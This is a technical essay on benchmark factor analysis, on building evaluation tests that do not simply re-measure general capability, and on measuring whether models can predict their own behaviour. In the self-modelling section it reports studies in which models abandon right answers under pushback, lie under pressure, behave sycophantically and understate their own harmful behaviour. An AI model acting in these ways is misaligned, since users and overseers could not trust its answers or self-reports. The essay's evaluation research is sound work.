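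A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores as well as the S-curve did. The model is also least reliable for new, hard benchmarks, and an early-warning test is most likely to start as one. Most scores on such benchmarks lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this leads them to overestimate how difficult the benchmarks are.

Principal components work well when the table is nearly full and the aim is to predict other scores, as in Ruan and colleagues' forecasts. The logistic model is better for a sparse table that covers many years of models. The common-factor model is in principle best for deciding whether a test measures something distinct, because it isolates what benchmarks share.

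In practice, the advantage of factors over components is less certain. Kearns held out each of 19 tests in turn and predicted it from the others. His factor-based model, which also used model size, beat principal components on 12 of the 19, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhu found that the first fitted factor alone predicted only 11% of the variance in four benchmarks of valuable work, while a plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77%. When benchmarks are this closely correlated, the data only weakly determine the direction of the leading factor, and different software can return slightly different results. It is therefore worth also computing the plain average and distrusting any residual that appears with only one of these measures of general capability.

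### How many factors to keep

Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, because some columns will correlate by chance. Parallel analysis uses such tables to decide which factors to keep. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of rows and columns as the real one and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the largest from each random table, the second-largest with the second-largest, and so on, and keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the random ones at the same rank.

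In Zhu's table, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its random threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the rule kept one factor. Kearns applied the same method to a leaderboard of open models and kept five factors.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | First factor or component | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of common variance | 1 |
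| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance | 5 |

Much of the difference in the last column may come from the number of models. In a random table with independent columns, the eigenvalues scatter around 1 and get closer to it as rows are added. With 96 rows and 12 columns, a second factor needs an eigenvalue above 1.57 to count. With 4,395 rows and 19 columns, the threshold is only about 1.1, which much weaker factors can pass. Kearns removed models with missing results but not near-duplicates, so his table probably holds fewer independent models than rows, which makes the threshold too low.

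Epoch AI's own component analysis falls between these results. The first component captured about half the variance, less than in the other tables, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included video, computer use and a factory-building game. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, as we would expect from a general factor, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

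The second component, the "Claudiness" dimension, was borderline in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and to two tests of operating a computer. It gave negative weights to tests of video (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest mathematics (−0.26). The five models at its other end were all from OpenAI. The component is more believable, despite its borderline result, because it sorts models by developer and matches what Anthropic is known to prioritise.

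Fitting more factors than the data support is also risky. The four-axis version of the ECI replaces the single capability with a weighted sum of four abilities: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering. Its table has only about six scores per test-taker, so many different arrangements of abilities fit it equally well. To get a stable answer, the analysts assumed, among other things, that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. This assumption is sensible for ranking models but awkward for early warning, because it pulls a new model with few scores towards the normal course of progress, and the warning is meant to catch departures from that course. No frontier model had taken the eight tests that mainly define the older question-answering axis, so the positions of these models on it are guesses that rest on assumptions instead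 of data.

For early warning, removing too few factors from the scores usually does less harm than removing too many. An analyst who removes only the general factor leaves Claudiness in the residuals, but can recognise it and allow for it. Removing four or five factors may also remove the first trace of a new ability.

### Computing and reading residuals

Once every model has a general factor, the analyst fits a line through the scores on the new test, and the residual is the distance from that line:

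residual = actual score − (intercept + slope × general factor)

The general factor must be estimated without the new test. Otherwise, a jump on the test raises the factor, which raises the predicted score and shrinks the residual. For the same reason, the analyst should fit the line without the model under examination.

Residuals in existing data mostly reflect specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models scored below prediction and Gemini models scored above it. When one developer's models all score above prediction, or all score below it, training priorities are a more likely explanation than a new kind of ability.

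Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides a ready-made residual, the gap between a model's domain index and its general index. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160, so its residual is +5. Because Epoch scales each domain index to match the general one, we can use the residual to find a model that is relatively strong at mathematics, but not a period in which all models improve faster at mathematics than at other things. The mathematics benchmarks are also part of the general index, which shrinks the residual. The cybersecurity index is more independent because it includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

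### Removing release date and model size

Zhu adjusts for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against date and subtracting it. This lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, with a wide margin of error. Zhu extracted three factors to compute these shares, because with only one factor the share is 100% by definition.

The fall was 14.9 points for the 96 configurations but 24.1 for the 89 distinct models. The plan, written before the analysis, predicted a fall of at least 15 points, so Zhu reports the 14.9-point fall as a failure. Zhu had based that threshold on a misreading of Kearns, taking the drop from 72% to 41% as the effect of removing model size when it was the effect of the logit.

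Kearns also removed the effect of model size. For each of 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, he fitted an S-curve to the scores against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Subtracting it reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. Among models of the same size, those that do better on one task therefore still tend to do better on others.

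Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so release date is often the only available substitute. The date trend contains real progress, so subtracting it leaves a residual that shows how a model compares with its contemporaries. A model that is better than its contemporaries at everything has a high residual after this adjustment, but none after subtracting the general factor. An early warning of a new kind of ability therefore requires subtracting the general factor. Adjusting for date is still a useful check on an orthogonal test, because a test can look unrelated to general capability across six years of models but be closely related to it among this year's models.

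### Zhu's two-step check

Zhu proposes two tests of whether a new benchmark measures anything existing ones do not. The structural test is to remove the date trend, fit the factor model and check whether the benchmark belongs to a factor of its own. The predictive test is to hide the benchmark's scores and predict them, once from the plain average of the other benchmarks and once from several factors. If the factors predict the scores better, the benchmark reflects some structure that the average misses.

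Zhu applied both tests to four benchmarks of economically valuable work. The benchmarks failed the structural test because parallel analysis kept only one factor. They passed the predictive test because three factors explained 80.8% of their variance, compared with 77.1% for the average. The mean squared error fell by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

The two tests disagreed because they differed in sensitivity. With 96 models, a second factor would have needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, which requires several benchmarks to share substantial variance beyond the general factor. The predictive test could detect an improvement of a few hundredths because it compared two predictions for the same models, which cancelled much of the noise. Its result also applied beyond the economic benchmarks. Extra factors improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks too, by slightly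 more on average, so the result shows that the whole table has more than one dimension but doesn't show that the economic benchmarks are special.

The predictive result holds for the two linear methods Zhu tried but reverses for the two based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. With only 96 models, the linear methods are more credible, but a gain this small is weak evidence for a separate ability.

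A benchmark that fails both tests may be orthogonal to the others, although Zhu's suggestion that it is only measuring the general trend of progress again is reasonable for most benchmarks. A single benchmark that is unrelated to all the others adds an eigenvalue of exactly 1 to the table, below the threshold of 1.57, so it fails the structural test. It also fails the predictive test, because neither the average nor the extra factors predict it. In Zhu's study, τ²-Bench, in which a model uses tools to help a simulated customer, partly fit this pattern. It grouped least closely with the other three economic benchmarks, and it was the only one of the four for which extra factors did not clearly help.

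Zhu says that a benchmark for something the table does not yet represent needs outside evidence. The most useful evidence for an orthogonal test would be a second, separately built test of the same ability that ranks the models in the same order.

### What the factor might be

Subtracting the general factor means different things in the "deep" world, where one ability underlies all the scores, and in the "contingent" world, where developers improve many separate abilities at once.

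In a deep world, a major advance raises the general factor, so evaluators would watch for a change in how fast general capability is rising. In tests on simulated data, a method by Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months under moderate noise, but it also produced false detections 38% of the time on average when there was no acceleration. On real scores, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was several months before the first reasoning models, but Ho and colleagues found the break in retrospect, using later scores.

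If the general factor is contingent, it is closer to a record of what developers have chosen to work on. Its loadings can then change when developers' priorities change, so a test that is uncorrelated with the factor this year may correlate with it next year because companies have started training for it. Analysts would need to refit the factor regularly and include models from several developers, since one company's purchase of training data could otherwise look like a new dimension of ability.

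There is little evidence about which world we are in. Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on the two worlds, notes that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if every improvement carried over to everything else. But that spending might also produce broad gains. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. In a purely contingent world, we might expect models to do much worse on the unreported benchmarks. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, compared with normal progress of 0.55 units a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. This fits a fairly deep world, although developers may also train for tasks that resemble the unreported benchmarks.

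Burnham suggests a more direct experiment: finding a benchmark of something unusual, absent from the training data, and seeing whether it follows the general factor. Outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. There is also a selection effect, because benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Building an orthogonal test amounts to running this experiment. Repeatable differences between models that general capability does not predict would be evidence for the contingent view, even if the test never raises an alarm.

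### A worked example

Suppose seven models take a new test with open-ended answers, so guessing would score close to zero. Their general-factor scores, estimated from other benchmarks, range from −1.5 to 1.5. The numbers are invented.

| General factor | Score | Score in logits | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 5.2% | −2.9 | −2.896 | −0.004 |
| −1.0 | 5.7% | −2.8 | −2.893 | +0.093 |
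| −0.5 | 4.7% | −3.0 | −2.889 | −0.111 |
| 0.0 | 5.2% | −2.9 | −2.886 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | −2.8 | −2.882 | +0.082 |
| 1.0 | 4.7% | −3.0 | −2.879 | −0.121 |
| 1.5 | 5.7% | −2.8 | −2.875 | +0.075 |

The average score is −2.886 logits. To get the slope, we multiply each model's general factor by its score, add up the products (0.05), and divide by the sum of the squared general factors (7.0). This formula works because the general factors average zero. The slope is 0.007, so a model three units more capable than another should score 0.02 logits higher. The correlation between the general factor and the score is 0.09. To get the residual spread, we divide the sum of the squared residuals by five (seven models minus the two numbers that define the line) and take the square root, which gives 0.098 logits.

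This initially looks like an excellent orthogonal test because the weakest and strongest models score about the same. The line predicts a score of only 5.4% for an even more capable model with a general factor of 2.0. A score of 10% would be 0.67 logits above that prediction, but whether that is a signal depends on the uncertainty in both the line and the new score.

The correlation of 0.09 comes from only seven models. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.71 to 0.79, so the test could be strongly related to general capability, either positively or negatively. Narrowing the interval to about 0.2 on either side would take roughly 100 models. Krakauer's finding that HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, have a correlation of only 0.04 should be read with the same caution, because some correlations in that analysis rest on as few as five models.

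The differences between the scores may also be noise. If each answer is an independent draw with a 5% chance of being right, the scores of equally able models would spread by about 0.10 logits on a test of 2,000 questions, which is as much as we see here. On a test of 200 questions, they would spread by about 0.32. We would expect a low correlation if these seven models were identical on the test, but also if they differed in an ability unrelated to *g*. To tell these apart, a tester would have to run the test again on fresh questions and see whether the same models score higher. This is much easier if the test includes tasks that current models can partly do.

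## Building tests that do not re-measure general capability

Test designers are bad at guessing which tests will correlate with general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues showed this with AI safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They calculated a capability score for 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks, then found its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. In this selection from their results, a higher test score means safer behaviour.

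| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
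| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

At least among the ethics tests, the results show in hindsight that capability strongly predicts whether a model knows what is right, but not whether it tends to do it. Ren and colleagues advise against relying even on this distinction without measuring a test's correlation with general capability. This finding is also discouraging for early warning, which is mostly about abilities, because tests of ability are the most likely to track general capability.

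Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.40 as low, including negative ones. But for early warning, a correlation of −0.67 is as bad as one of 0.67, because the general factor predicts the score equally well in both cases.

Sometimes the scoring rule alone determines whether a test re-measures general capability. When Ren and colleagues compared how well models judged their own confidence on MMLU, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The Brier score also rewards a model for being right, so it largely measured accuracy again. Calibration error, which measures only the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.20.

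### Cutting knowledge and reading demands

Most test questions require more than the ability they target. A planning puzzle with a page of rules also tests reading, and one set in a laboratory may also test chemistry. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities, such as drawing analogies and judging grammar. The more demanding methods lowered scores, especially for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Extra demands therefore widen the gap between weak and strong models, which makes scores track general capability more closely.

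Answer formats can also make a test re-measure general capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21% required structured output, such as the data format JSON, which can be difficult in itself. It recommends testing formatting and background knowledge separately, and adjusting scores for missing knowledge.

A test builder can check questions for unwanted demands before testing any model on them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called ADeLe, which rates each question on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A puzzle about what a person with a false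 belief will do might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

The ratings show that existing tests mix several kinds of demand. One benchmark of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Very few questions in the collection made only one kind of demand. So to estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions at each level whose ratings on the other scales were no higher. That filter is loose, because a level-4 logic question may still require level-4 knowledge of chemistry. Someone writing new questions can be stricter and reject any that rate above 1 for knowledge.

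According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the method predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, so its ratings of questions capture much of what makes them hard. But the ratings don't show how abilities vary across models. Tests of two conceptually distinct demands can still rank models identically if every developer that improves one ability also improves the other. ADeLe can help someone write an orthogonal test, but checking that it is orthogonal requires scores from many models.

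The main argument against cutting a test's demands is that a bare puzzle doesn't resemble real work, which makes it harder to show that the ability matters. One answer is to use the simple version for early warning and a realistic version to find out whether the ability carries over.

### Generating fresh, private items

A model may answer a published question from memory. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found evidence across 21 models that they had memorised psychological questionnaires and their scoring rules. Advanced models could choose answers that produced a requested score, with an average error of only 0.1 to 0.2 points. AI benchmarks carry the same risk when they reuse published material, and Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks took material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

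A program can produce new questions indefinitely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used one for part of its benchmark, NeuroCognition, which adapts three psychological tests for language models. One of these tests, Raven's Progressive Matrices, presents a grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and fill the gap. The program generated 200 text versions of these puzzles and stored the rule behind each, so it could check answers automatically. Such a program also makes it easy to give the same models a second set of questions to check reliability.

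Test questions generated by one program tend to resemble each other, and a developer who knows the design can write a similar program and train on its output. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, and they don't stay fully private if the tester sends them to a model running on the developer's servers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the design and some samples, use each set of questions once, and keep at least one differently worded version of the test in reserve.

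### Pairing each item with a control

Even a simple, fresh question requires some reading and reasoning. A control is a second version of the question that keeps the wording, length and answer format as similar as possible but doesn't require the target ability. If a model fails both versions, the result is little evidence about whether it has the target ability. If it fails only the main version, it probably lacks that ability.

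BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, already has pairs of this kind. Both versions of a question concern the same people and situation. In one, the context doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names a person may be relying on a stereotype. The other adds the missing information, which makes the question a test of reading comprehension. In Ren and colleagues' data, the correlation between scores and capability was −0.37 for the version without the answer and 0.77 for the version with it.

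Merging the two versions can hide this difference. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. It also found that tests with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes agreed more closely than tests of the same concept. A control in the same format helps cancel that effect.

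In NeuroCognition's test of spatial working memory, participants search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so having to remember their moves lowered the average by 0.08. Language models always received the record, so their scores reflect how well they used information, not how well they stored it.

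Another NeuroCognition task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, could be the basis for a pair of tests suited to language models. The test-taker sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice. A control version could use the same cards but announce each change. The gap between the two scores would then measure how well the model notices that a rule has stopped working. EBR-bench, built on the board game Earthborne Rangers, allows a similar comparison, with a model's first attempt as the control for its later ones.

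Controls roughly double the work, and a poor control can mislead. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a dispute over puzzles in which models had to find analogies between strings of letters. Models did badly, but critics argued that the puzzles also required counting, which is harder for a language model than for a person. A control without the counting would not have answered that objection, so a better control would keep the counting and remove the analogy.

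### Scoring the difference

Once every question has a control, the obvious score is the difference between the two versions, preferably in logits. The drawback is that differences are much noisier than the scores behind them. If the two versions have equally wide spreads and independent errors, then

reliability of the difference = (*R* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *R* is the average reliability of the two versions and *r* is the correlation between them. With reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the difference is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Half of the variation between models on the new score is noise, even though each version is a good test. Subtraction removes most of what the versions reliably share, while the noise from both remains.

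This problem gets worse as the control improves, because a good control correlates highly with the main version. The remedy is to add questions. If the new questions are as good as the originals, the figures change as follows.

| Questions in each version | Reliability of each version | Correlation between versions | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.50 |
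| Twice as many | 0.947 | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| Four times as many | 0.973 | 0.865 | 0.80 |
| Nine times as many | 0.988 | 0.878 | 0.90 |

A generator makes nine times as many questions affordable for short puzzles, but hardly for tasks that take a model several hours.

Subtracting the control score can also remove too much. Suppose the main version correlates at 0.6 with the general factor, the control correlates at 0.8 with it, and the two versions correlate at 0.8 with each other. The difference then correlates at −0.32 with the general factor, so weaker models appear to have more of the target ability. If the tester instead predicts each main score from the control score and keeps the residual, the correlation is only −0.07. But this requires enough models to estimate the prediction line, while subtraction works with a single model. With few models, it is safest to report both scores alongside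 the difference.

### Keeping items by their correlation with the general factor

Some questions will still follow the general factor more closely than others. The builder can find these by trying a large draft set on many models, and then discard them. The models should differ from one another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, used 114 models, selected so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

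If test builders select questions for their low measured correlation with the general factor, some will qualify by chance. Suppose 1,000 draft questions all have a true correlation of 0.4 with the general factor. In a sample of 20 models, about 90 of them will show a correlation below 0.1 by chance. A test made of those 90 will look uncorrelated with the general factor in that sample, but the correlation will appear when new models take the test.

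Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured a similar effect on safety benchmarks, with up to 192 models. Item response theory applies an S-curve like the one behind the ECI to single questions, and the steepness of the curve shows how sharply a question separates models. The researchers used half of the models to pick the 25 steepest questions. When they checked these questions on the other half, the questions kept only 28% of their steepness on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often depart from the human testing conditions that the standard estimation methods were designed for.

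A question with a wrong answer key also correlates weakly with general capability, so selecting questions only for low correlation will collect faulty ones. Each question should therefore also correlate with the others meant to measure the same ability, and the builder should check the final selection on models that were not used to choose it.

### Low correlations that mean nothing

Even a carefully built test can have a low correlation with the general factor for reasons that have nothing to do with the ability.

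When almost every model scores zero on a test, one lucky answer can determine the test's correlation with general capability. Suppose ten models take a hard test and only one gets a question right. The correlation is positive if that model is the strongest of the ten and negative if it is the weakest. A similar problem can occur when nearly all models score close to 100%, because their scores have little room to differ. Testers should check that scores differ more between models than between runs of the same model.

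Noise also lowers correlations. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the general factor)

Suppose a new test has a reliability of 0.25, the general factor has a reliability of 0.95, and the observed correlation is 0.30. The true correlation is about 0.30 / √(0.25 × 0.95), or 0.62. The test is therefore closely related to general capability, even though the observed correlation made it look nearly independent.

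This correction is a useful warning but a poor substitute for a better test. With 50 models, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.30 runs from about 0.02 to 0.53. After correction for noise, the interval runs from 0.05 to 1.09, which extends past 1, the highest possible correlation, and rules out almost no positive correlation. Raising the test's reliability from 0.25 to 0.90 would take about 27 times as many questions.

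Scores can vary widely between identical runs. On an easy image version of NeuroCognition's box-searching task, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A narrow range of models has a similar effect. Suppose a test correlates at 0.8 with the general factor across a wide range of models, and a tester keeps only models whose scores on that factor are a quarter as spread out. The expected correlation falls to about 0.32, although neither the test nor its relationship with capability has changed. Comparing only models released close together, as early warning requires, can lower the correlation in the same way. The best solution is to include small and cheap models from the same period as well as the leading ones,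 so that release dates stay close but capability varies.

It also helps to report the slope of the line that predicts test scores from the general factor. Selecting models by general capability doesn't change the slope on average if the relationship is a straight line, and neither does random noise in the test scores. But the slope does flatten when many models score at the test's minimum, so a slope near zero is convincing evidence of independence from general capability only if its margin of error is small and models differ reliably on the test.

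### Choosing abilities by theory or by statistics

A designer can choose the abilities to test from a theory of the mind or from patterns in existing scores. NeuroCognition, a benchmark designed to measure distinct abilities, takes the first approach. Across ten models, its average score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, so it still mostly measured general capability.

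The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. It also had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a separate test of abstract visual puzzles, the kind of outside support an orthogonal test needs. But that comparison used only six models, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. Even with all ten models, the interval around 0.09 would run from about −0.57 to 0.68.

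The difference may also reflect skill at reading pictures rather than skill at finding rules, since models sometimes invented features that weren't in the images. In the box-searching task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the image, even though the text added no information. Giving models the same Raven's puzzles in both formats could separate the two skills.

Theories from human psychology may also fit language models poorly. *Position* (2025) argues that a test validated on people may not measure the same trait in a model. NeuroCognition supports this, since people found it hard to remember where they had searched, while models struggled to use a record they already had. The tasks' order of difficulty roughly matched the human order for only two of the ten models. The labels on AI benchmarks are not much more reliable as a guide to what a test measures. Desai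 and colleagues found that tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as tests of the same one.

In September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, published a tool that takes the statistical approach. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fits item response curves with several dimensions to the answers of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without knowing what each benchmark was for, it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. These are some of the correlations with general reasoning:

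| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | 0.14 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 |

WildJailbreak is close to what an orthogonal test should look like. Its correlation with the safety dimension had an absolute value of 0.90, so its scores are not just noise, although its questions helped define that dimension. ToxiGen, on which models averaged 92%, correlated only weakly with either dimension. Ai2 suggests that the test is nearly saturated.

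BenchMIRT can also identify the questions that make a test track general reasoning. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 questions are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and these tended to measure general reasoning. Someone building an orthogonal test could remove such a group or score it separately. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep a test narrow. It uses data from more than 4,000 models to separate general capability from what is specific to each benchmark. Gains on BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes many difficult tasks, came from general capability. IFEval, which checks whether models follow precise instructions, had a distinct component that depended on tuning, not model size.

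Statistics can't identify an ability that no model has yet. Ai2 notes that the dimensions depend on the benchmarks supplied, and its models all date from March 2025 or earlier. Extra dimensions can also be hard to interpret. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few for HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, but could not identify what the others represented.

Early warning therefore has to begin with theory, and evaluators should then use statistics to reject tests that measure only general capability or noise. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2026) combines the two approaches for mathematics. It specifies 35 abilities in advance, links each question to the abilities it needs, and estimates a model's level on each one. For a new kind of ability, a shorter list would be safer, because 35 abilities are hard to tell apart with the few models available.

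### When developers train on the test

A test can stop being independent of general capability once developers start training for it. The companies with the most money and skill are likely to improve on it fastest, and their models also tend to be the best on other tests, so scores on the new test begin to correlate with general capability.

Hidden questions only delay this, because a developer can train on similar tasks without seeing them. Controls offer some protection, because if training mainly teaches a model to handle the format, scores on the main and control versions should both rise and the difference should change little. If only the main version improves, the tester can try the differently worded reserve test. Improvement there suggests that the model has gained the ability, which can deserve a warning even if it was trained deliberately. If the gain doesn't carry over, the model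 has probably learned only the published task.

A test that was uncorrelated with general capability can also become correlated with it without anyone targeting the test. Zhou and colleagues note that the factors researchers find in model scores have changed within a few months as new models appeared. ADeLe avoids part of this problem because it calculates each model's abilities without using other models' scores. But the correlation between two abilities still depends on which models exist, so it can change even when the ability scales do not.

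A sensible schedule is to re-estimate the test's correlation with general capability at least every three months, and sooner if a developer starts reporting scores on the test or a major new training method appears. Each check should use models released since the previous check, because including older models can hide a recent change. About 30 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. If fewer are available, the tester should report the wider margin of error instead of assuming that the test is still uncorrelated with general capability.

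The tester should also decide in advance when to retire the test as an early warning. For example, the tester could retire it once its correlation with the general factor, corrected for noise, exceeds 0.4 in two consecutive checks. The test could then join the score table as an ordinary benchmark while a replacement takes over, ideally after a period in which the tester runs both tests on the same models.

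## Testing whether a model can model itself

Checking a model's predictions about itself is easy, but showing that good predictions reflect knowledge of that particular model is harder, because models are trained on a lot of text about how AI systems behave in general.

### Four parts of self-modelling

Self-modelling covers at least four abilities, which a tester should score separately.

| Part | Example question | How a model could answer from text alone |
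|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts about itself | Which company trained you? | The answer is in its training data or prompt |
| Predicting its own behaviour | Would you drop a right answer if the user objected? | It has read how AI assistants usually behave |
| Reporting its internal states | Did anything alter your processing just now? | It can imitate people describing their thoughts |
| Recognising its situation | Is this conversation a test? | It has read many tests |

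Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, has also tested whether models reason about themselves during a task, which involves several of these parts at once.

### Ruling out the well-read model

A well-read model lacks what philosophers call "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it. The paper also describes a case in which models only seem to have such access. A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence and then state its temperature usually reports a high one, whatever the real setting. A different model shown the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature just as accurately.

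The control is therefore to put the same question, with the same information, to another predictor or about another subject. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did both for nine tests of behaviour, such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure. They used twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions, for example how often it would abandon a right answer in each of the MMLU subjects. These are the average correlations between the predictions and what the models did:

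| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

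The models' answers predicted behaviour just as well when the questions didn't refer to the model itself. Each model's answers also fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Noise doesn't explain this, because the answers were consistent when Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions. The study detected no advantage for frontier models over smaller ones. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that models understated their harmful behaviour.

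A self-prediction result means little if all models behave alike, since there is then nothing specific to each model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that about 4% of the reliable variation on a test of ordinary question answering was specific to each model, compared with up to 97% on tests of agents following a company's policies. The models were no better at predicting themselves on the agent tests. But they saw only the opening of each agent task, so they may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast.

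After adjusting for other models' behaviour, self-predictions made with the exact questions still had a small positive correlation (0.12) with what the model did. This may reflect self-knowledge, or the predictions may only capture more about the questions than the other models' average behaviour does.

### Predicting its own answers better than another model can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave the rival predictor a better chance by training it on the target model's answers. They collected the target's answers to simple prompts, such as continuing a sentence or a list of animals. They then fine-tuned the target on 30,000 questions about properties of those answers, such as the second letter or whether a number was even, and gave the rival the same training on the target's answers. Both models then predicted the target's answers on six datasets that neither had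 trained on, without writing out any reasoning.

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's answers | Accuracy on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own answers better than the other model could, so one model being stronger overall can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

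*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models trained on different data may each predict itself better than the other does simply because they differ, without introspection. In a further experiment that partly answers this objection, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A likely mechanism, which they call self-simulation, is that the model begins to produce the answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked to predict.

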